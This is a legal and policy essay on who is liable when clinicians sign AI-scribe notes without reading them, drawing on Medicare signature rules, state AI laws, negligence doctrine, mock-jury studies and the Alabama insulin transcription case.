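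Contractors and insurers often ask for more than the manual does. *Non-Physicians Acting as Scribes for Physicians* (2012, last reviewed January 2026), from the Medicare contractor CGS, describes a scribe as a "living recorder" who writes down in real time what the physician says and does. It calls the physician "ultimately accountable" and advises adding a physician's statement that the note accurately reflects the work done. It also asks both the scribe and the physician to document the real-time transcription, although CMS advises that doctors need not record who transcribed an entry. An AI scribe that summarises what the *patient* said does not fit the description of a living recorder well, but neither do many human scribes. Priority Health, a private insurer, treats a signature in its *Medical record signature requirements* as showing that the clinician has documented the service fully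 and accurately and has reviewed the record.

CMS does not accept late signatures on medical records, beyond the short delay that transcription causes. If a required signature is missing, the doctor can instead send an attestation, a signed statement that the entry is genuine and accurate. Only the entry's author may attest to it. CMS offers a model text in which the doctor confirms that the entry reflects "notations that I made" and is true, accurate and complete to the best of his or her knowledge. This wording fits an AI-drafted note badly, because the software made the notations and the doctor adopted them. CMS does not require the wording, so a doctor could change it to match what happened.

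The attestation can come long after the visit, except where a rule requires the signature before a certain event. For example, it cannot backdate the approval of a therapy plan. Late corrections to the content are harder. CGS (2025) advises doctors to amend records only occasionally, to mark, date and sign each change, and not to make amendments once a reviewer has asked for the records. A doctor may first notice an AI scribe's fabrication when that request arrives, and even an honest correction will then look like an attempt to improve the file. However, CMS told reviewers in 2024 that poor labelling of a correction should not by itself lead to a denial.

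A signature does not make up for weak content either. Under the manual, even a physician's signed attestation does not by itself prove medical necessity. A reviewer who believes that a hospital has broken a condition of participation must not refuse payment for that reason alone, and instead reports the hospital to the CMS regional office and the state inspection agency. Medicare may therefore pay for a visit even if the hospital authenticated the note improperly.

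The manual links signing to reviewing most explicitly in a passage about rubber stamps. CMS accepts a stamped signature only from a clinician who cannot sign because of a physical disability, and a clinician who uses the stamp certifies that they have reviewed the document. The manual defines a handwritten signature as a mark signifying "knowledge, approval, acceptance, or obligation". Because of the "or", a doctor could satisfy that definition by accepting a note without knowing what was in it.

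### "Dictated but not read"

Long before AI scribes, some doctors marked letters and reports "dictated but not read" to disclose that they had not checked the typed text against their dictation. The phrase can warn the next reader to be careful, and it may also be an attempt to disclaim responsibility for the typist's mistakes.

The notice "dictated but not read" has some value as a warning. The Canadian Medical Protective Association (CMPA), which helps doctors defend legal claims, accepts in *Dictated but not read* (2016) that the notice lets a report reach the patient's file without delay. If another doctor urgently needs a scan result, getting an unchecked report today may be better than waiting until next week for a checked one. The CMPA advises the author to review the report at the first opportunity. A reader should contact the author if the entry is ambiguous or an error in it could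 have serious consequences.

A note saying that the author has not read the report probably fails as a disclaimer. The Canadian Medical Protective Association (CMPA) expects that a Canadian court could hold the author to a high standard if they knew that colleagues would rely on the unread text. The court would consider how long the report stayed unread and why, and would be unlikely to accept administrative convenience as a reason. A transcriptionist who typed the report negligently would probably bear part of the responsibility. A second doctor who relied on the report, knowing that nobody had checked it, might also be sued. The CMPA applies all of this to speech recognition software as well as to human typists.

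The notice can also hurt a doctor who later needs the record as evidence. Years after the visit, the doctor may not remember the patient and may discover only during a lawsuit that the record is wrong. According to the CMPA, if the doctor then disputes the record, a court may draw an adverse inference, that is, hold it against the doctor that he or she never checked the record.

American advice is blunter. Medical Economics' *Dictated, but not read* warns that a typist who drops the word "not" can reverse a doctor's meaning, and that a patient's lawyer could use the stamp at trial. Horty Springer (2016), a law firm that advises hospitals, concluded that a longer disclaimer blaming voice recognition software for any errors would probably increase the doctor's risk, because an injured patient could argue that the doctor was too busy to check the entry or did not care. The firm quotes guidance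 from WPS, another Medicare contractor, that such statements do not remove the provider's responsibility and that the provider should verify the information before signing. Jeffery Woods, a risk educator at the malpractice insurer SVMIC, gave a similar warning. AAPC, an organisation for medical coders, passed it on to a practice whose software vendor had suggested a disclaimer.

These are predictions by people who advise doctors. Horty Springer and the CMPA cite no court decision on the effect of the words, and part of Horty Springer's evidence that juries dislike them is an anonymous message board post. Still, doctors' defenders and Medicare contractors agree here, though their interests would normally differ. A court seems unlikely to excuse a doctor from a duty to check because the doctor announced that he or she had not checked.

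The position is clearer for payment. CGS's *SIGNATURES* (2013) lists forms of signature that reviewers will count as errors, including "signed but not read", "signed before reading" and "electronically signed and sent without review to avoid delay". "Electronically signed by" and "reviewed by" are acceptable. CSSC Operations' *Medicare Medical Records* rejects transcribed documents without a signature "finalizing and approving" them. A doctor who signs a note without reading it therefore risks losing the payment if the signature line says so, but has a valid signature if they sign in the ordinary way.

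Hospitals have extended their advice against disclaimers from dictated notes to AI-drafted ones. Beaumont, a health system in Michigan, told its doctors that a disclaimer about dictation software gave them no legal protection and would draw attention to possible errors. Northern Light Health (2025), in Maine, gives emergency doctors an approved sentence recording that AI helped to generate the note and that the patient was informed and did not object. It tells them to avoid any additional disclaimers, since the provider is accountable for accuracy. The approved sentence usefully tells readers how the note was produced without suggesting that someone else is responsible for its mistakes.

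### Texas and California write review into statute

Two American states have gone further and made human review a separate legal condition. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since 1 September 2025, allows health care practitioners to use AI for diagnostic purposes if they meet certain conditions, which include reviewing all records created with AI consistently with Texas Medical Board standards. Practitioners must also tell patients about the diagnostic use.

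Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. As introduced in the Texas Legislature, it covered AI for "diagnostic or other purposes" and would have required practitioners to review the information for accuracy *before* entering it in the patient's record. A committee version dropped "other purposes" but still required a review to ensure that the data was accurate. A House amendment then replaced the express duty of accuracy with the reference to the Medical Board's standards. The final law therefore sets no deadline for the review and does not itself define what a review involves.

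It is uncertain whether the Texas law covers an ordinary AI scribe, but it seems to apply only when practitioners use AI for diagnosis. The phrase "all records created with artificial intelligence" is broad enough to include a visit note, but it appears in a list of conditions for using AI diagnostically, and the legislature had removed the words that would have covered other uses. Pierce's article for the Texas Medical Association, *New Law Requires Texas Physicians to Disclose AI, Provide Guardians EHR Access*, also describes the duty as one for practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes. On this reading, the section would cover a tool that suggests a diagnosis or treatment from the patient's record, but not one that only writes up the conversation. Many products are adding such suggestions, so a practice in Texas would be unwise to rely on the distinction. The attorney general can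 seek up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a knowing one, and a licensing agency can discipline a practitioner after three violations.

California's law covers messages to patients rather than the medical record itself. The California Legislature (2024) passed it as AB 3030, now section 1339.75 of the Health and Safety Code, and the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) still listed it as existing law in August 2026. A hospital, clinic or doctor's office that uses generative AI to produce a communication about a patient's clinical information must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and instructions for contacting a human. The disclaimer is not required if a licensed or certified human provider has read and reviewed the communication. The Medical Board of California (2024) described this exemption as covering written communications, which suggests that a spoken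 AI message would need the disclaimer even if a provider had reviewed it.

This law would cover an AI-drafted letter explaining test results, but not a note that only other clinicians use. It does not require a signature or require the reviewer to vouch for accuracy. Still, its phrase "read and reviewed" is more direct than anything in the federal hospital rule because it explicitly mentions reading. A provider who signs the letter without reading it does not qualify for the exemption, even if every word is correct. The law firm Duane Morris notes that the statute lists no specific penalties and leaves the discipline of doctors to their medical boards.

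California in effect requires a version of "dictated but not read" on AI messages that nobody has checked, while Medicare contractors reject similar wording on clinical records. The two positions are compatible because the Californian disclaimer informs patients who would otherwise assume that a clinician wrote the message, and the law does not treat it as a release from liability. The law also gives providers a reason to count a very brief look as a review so that they can omit the disclaimer. A patient who receives a message without the disclaimer cannot tell whether the review was careful.

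Official bodies elsewhere have mostly relied on guidance, as in England and Australia. The Canadian Medical Protective Association refers doctors to their provincial regulators and hospitals, which may set a deadline for reviewing and signing dictation. The University of Calgary gives clinicians a script for asking patients to consent to an AI scribe. In it, the clinician promises to review, edit and approve the note before it enters the record. A doctor who uses the script and then signs the draft unread breaks that promise as well as a professional rule.

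### A note signed after five seconds

Suppose a doctor finishes a telephone consultation and the AI scribe displays a 400-word note. It includes findings from a physical examination that never took place. Five seconds later the doctor clicks "Sign", and the system records the doctor's name, the date and the time. At 240 words a minute, a fairly ordinary reading speed, the doctor could have read about 20 of the 400 words.

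| Requirement | Does the signature meet it? |
|---|---|
| US hospital guidance: the entry exists and the signer can display it | Yes |
| US hospital guidance: the signer actively approves it, with a separate date and time | Yes |
| US hospital guidance: the signer takes a specific action to verify accuracy | In form, if the click is the action; not in substance, if verifying means checking |
| Medicare: the treating clinician's signature affirms that the note adequately documents the care | Yes, although the affirmation is wrong |
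| Texas, if the tool counts as diagnostic: review consistent with the Medical Board's standards | Doubtful |
| California, if the text is a letter to the patient: a licensed provider has read and reviewed it | No |

The row on verifying accuracy is the difficult one. A doctor who signs a 400-word note after five seconds has not verified it in the ordinary sense of the word, and a hospital inspector who knew the facts could fairly call this a breach. But the guidance places the duty on the hospital, which must have a *method* for making authors verify their entries. A button that signs the note, with a policy stating that signing confirms accuracy, looks like such a method. Under the 2009 instructions, inspectors sample records for dated, timed and properly authenticated entries, examine the hospital's policies, and determine whether staff authenticate documents after creating them. The instructions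 do not include comparing the length of a note with the time the doctor spent on it, so the five-second signature would probably pass.

A stronger attestation would not change much. Typical wording, according to UTHealth Houston, states that the provider personally performed the services and has "reviewed and verified" that the documentation accurately reflects the encounter. If the software inserts that sentence automatically, the doctor can make this far more detailed claim with the same click and in the same five seconds. The sentence could even leave the doctor worse off in matters of false claims and professional discipline, because it turns a careless approval into a specific false statement about having reviewed the note.

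The time of signing may be used as evidence that a doctor did not read a record. UTHealth Houston's compliance office lists "metadata showing rapid sign-off" among the risks in an audit, along with identical note structures and visits coded as more complex than they were. An audit trail, the stored log of who created, opened, changed and signed a record, could show that a doctor approved thirty long notes in three minutes, which is too little time to have read them.

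A single short interval proves less, because the doctor may have read the draft on another screen while the software was still writing it, or the note may take only five seconds to read properly, as when it records just a clean wound and the removal of stitches. A long interval doesn't prove that anyone read the note either, since a doctor can open it, see another patient and sign it twenty minutes later. To interpret the signature, an auditor would want to know when the draft first appeared, how long it was open and what the doctor changed. The hospital and Medicare rules in the table require only the identity of the signer and, in hospitals, the time of the signature.

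## When missing an error is negligent

A doctor who signs a 400-word note after five seconds may satisfy the signing rules and still be negligent. A doctor can also break a signing rule without being liable to the patient. In the United States, negligence law comes mostly from state courts and varies between states, but a claim normally has four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage. In *Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes*, Unutzer applies these elements to AI scribes and concludes that existing law covers them without much difficulty.

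### One missing allergy

Suppose a patient tells her doctor that penicillin once made her throat swell. The AI scribe leaves this out of the draft, and the doctor signs the note unread. Three weeks later a doctor at another clinic reads the note and prescribes amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. The patient has a severe reaction and spends two days in intensive care.

Duty is the easiest element to prove. The first doctor was treating the patient, and according to Unutzer, American courts have recognised a professional duty to prepare competent medical records.

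Breach depends on what a reasonable doctor would have done with the draft. Signing it unread is strong evidence of carelessness. But a doctor who read it properly and overlooked a missing line may have met the legal standard of reasonable care, because reasonable doctors sometimes miss things.

To establish causation, the patient must show that reading the draft would likely have revealed the missing allergy and that a corrected note would likely have stopped the prescription. If an interpreter had never translated the patient's remark, the first doctor could not have learned of the allergy by reading the draft. Failing to read it would still be careless, but it would not have caused the reaction. The patient also could not show causation if the other doctor never opened the note, or ignored a penicillin warning elsewhere in the file. Under the New York case *Lee v Kamdar*, the negligence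 must be a "substantial factor" in producing the injury, but it need not be the only cause.

The damage includes hospital bills, lost earnings and pain. If a pharmacist had questioned the prescription and the patient had never taken the drug, she would have had no claim worth bringing, even though the note would have been just as wrong and the doctor just as careless. Unutzer thinks the whole chain of events is unlikely for any single note. The risk grows with the number of notes a doctor signs, and it is higher in places where patients rarely see the same clinician twice.

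### The next clinician's duty to check

The second doctor should probably have asked about allergies before prescribing a penicillin. The patient can therefore sue the second doctor too, but that usually doesn't release the first. Clinicians write notes so that colleagues can rely on them, and a court would readily find that reliance foreseeable. In many American states, a jury can divide responsibility between the two doctors by percentage.

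Cases about radiology reports show how much the law can expect of a clinician who receives someone else's document. In a case decided in New York in 2008, specialists had received a written report suggesting another chest X-ray within three months to look for a possible lung nodule. Justice Maltese ruled that they had a duty to tell the patient about the finding and the suggestion.

Some errors are visible to anyone who reads the whole document. The Tennessee Court of Appeals described one in *Cunningham v. Jones* (Highers, 2008), an appeal over whether the case should have gone to trial. A radiology report listed "renal failure" under "Indications", but its findings indicated that the patient did not have renal failure. A reader could see the conflict without a recording or memory of the visit. The missing allergy is harder to catch for the second doctor, who was not there when the patient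 mentioned it and can discover it only by asking her again.

A signature can make an unread document more damaging to the person who signed it. *Failure to review radiology report*, a case study from the Texas malpractice insurer TMLT, concerns a doctor who had initialled a radiology report on a patient with a lung nodule. The patient later died of cancer. Initials usually mean that the doctor has read the report. Physicians who reviewed the case for the defence criticised the doctor for not having done so, and a jury is unlikely to be more forgiving. Many of these reviewers said they read every report they receive, even if they have already discussed the findings with the radiologist.

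NORCAL Group, another malpractice insurer, describes a report error that delayed a lung cancer diagnosis by a year. The primary defendants were the people most likely to have caused the error. But NORCAL concluded that two other doctors also had clear opportunities to catch the mistake: a radiologist who had signed by proxy, and the patient's primary care physician, who got the report afterwards. The parties settled, so the case sets no precedent, but it shows how an insurer assesses each person who could have stopped an error.

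Juries have awarded large sums over misread and mistyped records, though the signer has not always paid. In the Alabama insulin case, the doctor prescribed 8 units but the transcript said 80. According to *Transcription error results in medication dose that is fatal*, the patient's estate sued the hospital and three transcription companies, whose liability rests partly on other rules. The account does not list the dictating doctor among the defendants. Birmingham Medical News' *Legal Perils of Problematic Transcription* adds that the doctor did not know the hospital had outsourced the typing. In another case, over an abnormal heart test, the cardiologist settled before trial, and the jury returned a $3.5 million verdict against the hospital that an appeal court upheld. *Misreading of test results causes more harm* reports that the jury heard about the hospital's own policy, under which staff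 would flag a report that no physician had signed or recorded within 72 hours. If a hospital writes a strict policy on reviewing AI drafts, a jury may likewise hear about it.

Such claims seem to be rare. *Speech recognition technology for EDs may increase malpractice risks* cites an analysis of 51,000 closed malpractice claims that found nine involving harm from speech recognition errors, or about one in 5,700. This is apparently the analysis that Topaz, Schaffer and colleagues (2018) published in *Medical Malpractice Trends*. The number is a poor measure of how often such errors hurt people, because most injured patients never sue, and an insurer's file may list a wrong dose but not the speech recognition error that caused it. The analysis also predates AI scribes.

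### How a court decides what a careful doctor would do

In New York, a patient needs expert medical evidence to prove a departure from accepted practice, unless the matter is within laypeople's ordinary experience. Jurors would probably need an expert to tell them whether a reasonable reader would have noticed the missing allergy and whether amoxicillin caused the reaction, even though a lawyer could argue that everyone understands what it means to sign something unread.

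American experts usually appear for one side, and the jury chooses between them. German courts appoint independent experts, whose opinions are often decisive, as Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. A German expert's personal view of how closely doctors should read AI drafts could therefore matter more than an American expert's.

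Experts have traditionally testified about custom, meaning what other doctors normally do. Some American jurisdictions have moved towards asking what a reasonable physician would do, according to *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). The difference could decide a case about hurried approval if most doctors come to skim AI drafts and sign them. A doctor who did the same would have a strong defence under the older test. Under the newer one, other doctors' habits would be evidence of reasonable care but would not settle the matter. Chief Justice Shirley Abrahamson of Wisconsin made this point in a concurring opinion in *Norvin Lewis v. Physicians Insurance Company of Wisconsin* (Wilcox, 2001), a case about a sponge that nurses had left inside a patient.

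Outside medicine, American courts have long been willing to find a common practice careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an available precaution. English law gives doctors more protection. Since *Bolam* (1957), doctors are not normally negligent if they follow a practice accepted by a responsible body of medical opinion, but since *Bolitho* (1997) a court may reject a practice that has no logical basis.

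A defence expert could find evidence that most doctors do not read drafts closely. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told Medical Economics that after 49 perfect notes nobody would be fully attentive to the fiftieth. Shryock reports that the university has no technical way to confirm that a physician has read a note before signing it. In response, the patient's expert would cite the federal guidance on verifying accuracy, the hospital's own policy and the advice of malpractice insurers. Healthcare Dive lists similar recommendations from experts, including that clinicians verify every draft before signing, while the visit is still fresh in their minds.

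The written standard is thus much stricter than what many doctors probably do. It is also easier to argue for in court, because defending the common practice would require an expert to testify openly that competent doctors sign notes they have not read. Arguing that most careful doctors read quickly, concentrating on drugs, allergies and the plan, seems a far more promising defence than arguing that nobody reads the notes at all.

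Using an AI scribe may also become customary. Wachter called it "almost" an expectation of practice, though the 28 percent of American physicians who use AI for documentation are well short of a national custom. As use spreads, patients will find it harder to argue that a doctor was careless merely for using the software, but the standard for checking its notes would not drop. A doctor who still typed every note would not become negligent just for being in the minority. The patient would have to show that an AI scribe would have prevented the harm, and the doctor could cite the comparison by Reddy and colleagues, in which clinicians' notes scored higher than the software's.

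### The Hand formula

Judge Hand later offered a way to decide whether a precaution is worth taking. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge had broken loose in New York Harbor while the attendant who should have been aboard was away. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three things: the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting loss (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Someone who omits a precaution is careless if

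B < P × L.

For a doctor deciding whether to read a draft, B is the cost of reading it. Suppose reading costs $3 per note and would avert a $50,000 harm once in every 2,000 notes. Then P × L is $50,000 divided by 2,000, or $25 per note. Because $3 is less than $25, skipping the reading is negligent under the formula. These figures are invented, and different ones can reverse the result.

| Assumption | B | P × L | Careless not to read? |
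|---|---|---|---|
| Reading averts a $50,000 harm once in 2,000 notes | $3 | $25 | Yes |
| The harm is rarer, once in 20,000 notes | $3 | $2.50 | No |
| The harm is smaller, $5,000 once in 2,000 notes | $3 | $2.50 | No |
| The note is very long and takes $30 of the doctor's time to read | $30 | $25 | No |
| The harm is rare but very large, $5 million once in 20,000 notes | $3 | $250 | Yes |

If reading a note costs $3 and a harm costs $50,000, reading is worth its cost as long as it averts at least about one harm per 16,700 notes. The $3 figure values the doctor's time at $108 an hour, since a 400-word note takes 100 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. The doctor's time would have to be worth more than $900 an hour before reading a note cost more than the $25 it saved.

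P is the chance that reading this note will prevent an injury, not the software's error rate. If one draft in 200 contains a dangerous error, a reader catches half of these, and one in five of the caught errors would otherwise have injured someone, then reading prevents one injury in 2,000 notes. But if tired doctors catch only one dangerous error in twenty, reading prevents one injury in 20,000 notes, and under the formula they no longer have to read. It would be odd to excuse doctors from reading because they read badly. A court could avoid this by using the catch rate of a reasonably attentive reader, or by asking whether a better precaution was available.

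The formula works best when applied to each additional bit of care. Checking only drugs and allergies might cost 50 cents and avert $20 of the expected $25 loss. Reading the rest of the note would cost another $2.50 and avert the remaining $5, which is still worthwhile. If the rest of the note accounted for only $2 of the loss, the formula would require the short check but not the full read. With an AI scribe, weighing each check separately is more realistic than choosing between reading everything and reading nothing. It would also give a respectable defence to a doctor who checked the medication list but missed an error in the family history.

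Courts seldom do this arithmetic in malpractice cases. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, lists the likelihood of harm, its severity and the burden of precautions as the main factors in negligence, but doesn't require anyone to put a price on them. Malpractice juries mostly hear experts describe professional practice. The best-known exception is *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which the Washington Supreme Court held eye doctors negligent for not testing a patient under 40 for glaucoma, although the profession did not routinely test people that young. The disease affected only about one in 25,000 people under 40, but the test was simple, cheap and harmless. The court's reasoning resembles Hand's, but few courts elsewhere have followed it. The calculation would also be hard to do for AI scribes, because no one has measured how often reading a draft prevents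 an injury.

### The "captain of the ship"

The liability discussed so far depends on the signer's own carelessness. Vicarious liability would instead make the signer pay for a helper's carelessness. Legal commentators often confuse the two when they discuss AI scribes. Shryock reports that they apply a version of the "captain of the ship" doctrine that holds the directing physician responsible for errors that he or she could have caught. That version is much narrower than the original doctrine, and ordinary negligence law already makes a doctor liable for carelessly missing such an error.

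It takes its name from a Pennsylvania Supreme Court case, *McConnell v. Williams* (Stern, 1949). In December 1943, an obstetrician in Philadelphia delivered a baby by caesarean section. The mother was bleeding heavily and needed all his attention, so he handed the baby to a hospital intern to tie the cord and put silver nitrate drops in her eyes to prevent infection. According to a nurse, the intern squirted in far too much and did not rinse it out. The child lost her right eye, and the left was permanently scarred. Her parents argued that the obstetrician was responsible for the intern's carelessness, though they did not accuse him of being careless himself.

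The trial court dismissed the claim, but the Supreme Court sent it back for a jury to decide. Justice Stern wrote that the test was whether the obstetrician had the right to control how the intern did the work, even if he didn't use that right. The obstetrician had testified that everyone in the operating room was subject to his orders. Stern compared his authority to that of a captain over everyone on board a ship, and concluded that a jury could treat the intern as his temporary employee. A dissenting judge objected that the obstetrician had neither hired nor paid the intern and could not dismiss him.

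The doctrine arose when charitable hospitals were largely immune from lawsuits, so a patient injured by a hospital employee might have nobody to sue except the surgeon. As courts abolished that immunity, the doctrine lost its main purpose. Pennsylvania itself abandoned it in the 1970s. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected it in 2001, in an opinion by Justice Wilcox that listed courts in Iowa, New Jersey, Ohio, Oregon, Tennessee, Texas and West Virginia that had also done so.

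In the Wisconsin case, two hospital nurses had miscounted the sponges, and both sides agreed that the surgeon had not been negligent. The patient's damages were $150,000, but the hospital belonged to the county, and a statute capped its liability at $50,000. The court refused to make the surgeon pay the remaining $100,000. It reasoned that modern operating rooms divide the work among specialists, and that hospitals can insure against their own employees' mistakes.

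Some courts still accept the doctrine. MDedge's *‘Captain of the ship’ doctrine* describes a Colorado case in which it prevented a widow from recovering damages from the hospital, because responsibility had passed to the surgeon, and a 2006 California case in which an appeal court held that the jury should have been told about it. However, in a case over gallbladder surgery, the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit (2010) upheld a trial judge's refusal to instruct the jury on the doctrine.

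Even where courts still apply it, the doctrine fits software badly. Vicarious liability makes one person answer for a helper's negligence, but software cannot be negligent because it owes no duty of care. The doctor can choose whether to use an AI scribe and can edit its output, but cannot direct how the model turns a transcript into sentences the way a surgeon can direct an intern. Stern distinguished between a hospital that supplies an intern and one that supplies "mere mechanical implements or medicines". An AI scribe fits more naturally into the second group, although a lawyer could reply that the implements of 1949 did not listen to patients and write their histories.

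A better argument for holding signers strictly to their signatures would rely on a nondelegable duty, which a person remains responsible for even after giving the work to someone else. Chief Justice Abrahamson raised the idea in the Wisconsin case, but the parties had not argued it. If keeping an accurate record were such a duty, a signer might have to pay for an error that no careful reader could have found, such as the interpreter's missing allergy, even though the signer would owe nothing under ordinary negligence law. No public decision has yet applied either theory to an AI scribe.

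### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

Researchers have tested how people assign blame when a doctor uses AI and a patient suffers harm. None of these experiments involved an AI-drafted record, so they are indirect evidence about how people would blame someone who signed one.

In the first study, Tobia and colleagues gave American adults a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or an unusually high one, and her physician accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the treatment harmed her. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the test in the United States and Germany, and included German physicians because doctors serve as court experts there.

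Michael Bernstein and colleagues studied radiologists instead. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how more than 1,300 people judged lawsuits over a missed brain bleed and a missed chest abnormality. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had found the problem. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a March 2026 follow-up in which AI always flagged the brain scan, and the researchers varied how many times the radiologist had looked at it.

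| Experiment | Participants in the analysis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tobia and colleagues | 1,356 American adults | When AI advised the standard dose, accepting it scored 5.77 and rejecting it 3.87 |
| Tacconelli and colleagues | 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults, 248 German physicians | For the same choice, Americans gave 5.45 and 4.74; German physicians gave 6.03 and 5.31 |
| Brown University | More than 1,300 people | For the brain bleed, 56% sided with the patient when there was no AI, 50% when AI also missed it, and nearly 75% when AI found it |
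| Penn State | 282 people | Nearly 75% found a breach of duty after one look at the scan, and 53% after two |

People tended to blame doctors more for rejecting correct advice than for accepting wrong advice. In the chemotherapy story, the treatment always did harm, so accepting the AI's advice meant following a bad recommendation. Participants in the first experiment still rated doctors who accepted advice, whether standard or unusual, above doctors who rejected either kind. The penalty for rejecting standard advice was much smaller among Americans in the later experiment, 0.71 points compared with 1.90, although differences between the samples may explain some of this. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, the later participants judged accepting and rejecting it about equally.

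These results may be less reassuring for a doctor who signs a bad draft, even though that doctor has also gone along with a machine's mistake. Choosing a chemotherapy dose means predicting what will help, and a physician may reasonably think that the software predicts better. A visit note, by contrast, records what happened in a room where the doctor was present, so jurors may well expect the doctor to know whether he or she examined the patient. They might forgive a missed allergy in a long draft and still be harsh about an invented physical examination.

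Evidence about error rates could also have a different effect in cases involving AI scribes. In the radiology experiment, when both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, half of the participants sided with the patient. That fell to a third when participants learned how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan. Knowing that the AI missed bleeds too made the radiologist's mistake look more understandable. With AI scribes, a high error rate is as good an argument for the patient as for the doctor, since a doctor who knew that the drafts were often wrong had more reason to read them.

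The follow-up study is probably the most useful for signers. The radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion in both versions of the story, but far fewer people found a breach when the radiologist had examined the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. A doctor who can show a separate effort to check, perhaps by writing down the main findings before opening the AI's draft, might get similar sympathy, but nobody has tested this with notes.

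Mock jurors also have an easier task than real ones. Tobia and colleagues acknowledge that their participants heard no experts arguing for either side. Their study also measured blame after an injury, not how likely a way of working was to cause one. A doctor who accepted AI text because jurors might be lenient could injure more patients and face more lawsuits.

### No public malpractice ruling yet

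In September 2026, Healthcare Dive reported no public malpractice cases tied to AI scribes. Bill Satterwhite, a physician and lawyer at Huron Consulting Group, warned that this "doesn't mean there are zero", because such cases move slowly through the courts. Many also settle privately. In late October, the malpractice case that Shryock described was still hypothetical.

The Criterion AI's blog post *AI medical scribe litigation playbook* claims that patients have filed three malpractice suits over AI scribe errors, in California, Texas and Massachusetts, and that its writer is an expert witness in one. No court record or news report has confirmed this. Even if the suits exist, a complaint contains only one side's allegations and does not establish how a court would treat an unread draft.

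Courts have begun to rule on the evidence such a case would need. In 2026, a Washington State judge ruled that patients had no right to the audio from an AI scribe and treated it as administrative material similar to handwritten notes, according to the AMA's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. The dispute was about access, not malpractice. A patient who sues can usually demand relevant evidence from the other side, but the ruling makes it harder to find out before suing whether the recording would support a claim, and the clinic may have deleted it by the time a lawsuit begins.

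Legislatures could change the rules before courts have had much chance to apply them. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. One of its arguments is that a physician may be unable to verify what information a system used to recommend a treatment. This argument is weaker for AI scribes, because the doctor took part in the conversation that the software summarised. If a product's instructions tell doctors to review each draft, a doctor who signed one unread did not use the product as intended, so such a law might not protect that doctor.

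## When hospitals, transcription companies and software vendors are liable

The liability shield that the American Medical Association wants for physicians would leave injured patients to seek compensation from hospitals and vendors. Patients can already sue both in some circumstances. The best-known American example is the Alabama insulin case, which began in 2008, when typists still produced the drafts.

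### The death of Sharron Juno

Sharron Juno, a 59-year-old diabetic, went to Thomas Hospital in Fairhope, Alabama, with a clogged dialysis port. The hospital discharged her on 18 March 2008, and her doctor sent her to a rehabilitation facility. He dictated a discharge summary that included her medicines. According to the Associated Press, he dictated it by phone, and a computer system relayed the dictation to India.

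Thomas Hospital had hired an American company, Precyse Solutions, to do its transcription. Precyse subcontracted the work, and the doctor did not know that it went abroad. According to Business Alabama's *Top Dollar Jury Awards*, Skip Finkbohner, the lawyer for Juno's family, traced the work through a shell company to Medusind Solutions in Mumbai and Sam Tech Datasys in New Delhi. The summary came back with three serious errors, one of which changed 8 units of Levemir, a long-acting insulin, to 80.

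The doctor never reviewed or signed the summary. The hospital had a form with the correct dose, but staff could not get it because the records department was scanning it. *Transcription error results in medication dose that is fatal* recounts that a nurse instead took the doses from the unsigned summary and wrote them on an admission order that already carried the doctor's signature. Nobody at the rehabilitation facility questioned the order, and staff gave Juno 80 units. Her heart and breathing stopped, and she died on 27 March without regaining consciousness.

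The order therefore had the doctor's real signature next to a dose he had never seen. Colin Luke, a health care lawyer, warned in Birmingham Medical News that if a signature gets onto a transcript by mistake or with a single keystroke, the doctor will find it very hard to show that he or she did not mean what was written. Juno's doctor seems to have avoided that problem, since accounts of the trial do not name him as a defendant and the family argued that other people had created the false order.

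| Defendant | Part in the error | Evidence or argument against it |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas Hospital | Prepared the order | Staff relied on an unsigned, unreviewed transcript; the family argued that this broke the hospital's own procedures |
| Precyse Solutions | Held the transcription contract and subcontracted the work | Its officials said that the subcontractors met American accuracy standards, which the subcontractors denied; six former employees testified about poor transcripts |
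| Medusind Solutions | Received the work in Mumbai | Finkbohner said that transcripts should have had a quality check there, and that nobody followed the procedure |
| Sam Tech Datasys | Typed the summary | Its transcriptionists wrote 80 units instead of 8 |

The hospital said it did not know that the work was going to India. Finkbohner argued that the hospital had authorised the move to save money, about 2 cents per line of text according to testimony. A jury could find the hospital negligent either way, for not checking the quality of the work if it knew about the move, or for not asking where the work was done if it didn't.

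In December 2012, the jury found all the defendants negligent and awarded $140 million, twice what Finkbohner had suggested. The award is a poor guide to what a similar death would cost a hospital in another state, because Alabama allows only punitive damages for wrongful death, even when the defendant was merely careless. The jury therefore set the amount as a punishment rather than as compensation for the family's losses. Alabama courts also do not divide these damages among the wrongdoers, a rule the Alabama Supreme Court discussed in 1988 after recently refusing to change it. As a result, it is impossible to tell from the verdict how much the jury blamed the hospital and how much it blamed the typists.

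The hospital said it would appeal. According to Business Alabama, the hospital, Precyse and Medusind later settled confidentially, and Sam Tech did not contest the verdict. In another account, one of the Indian companies settled just before the jury returned. The family may have received far less than $140 million, and because of the settlements, there is no appeal ruling for later courts to follow.

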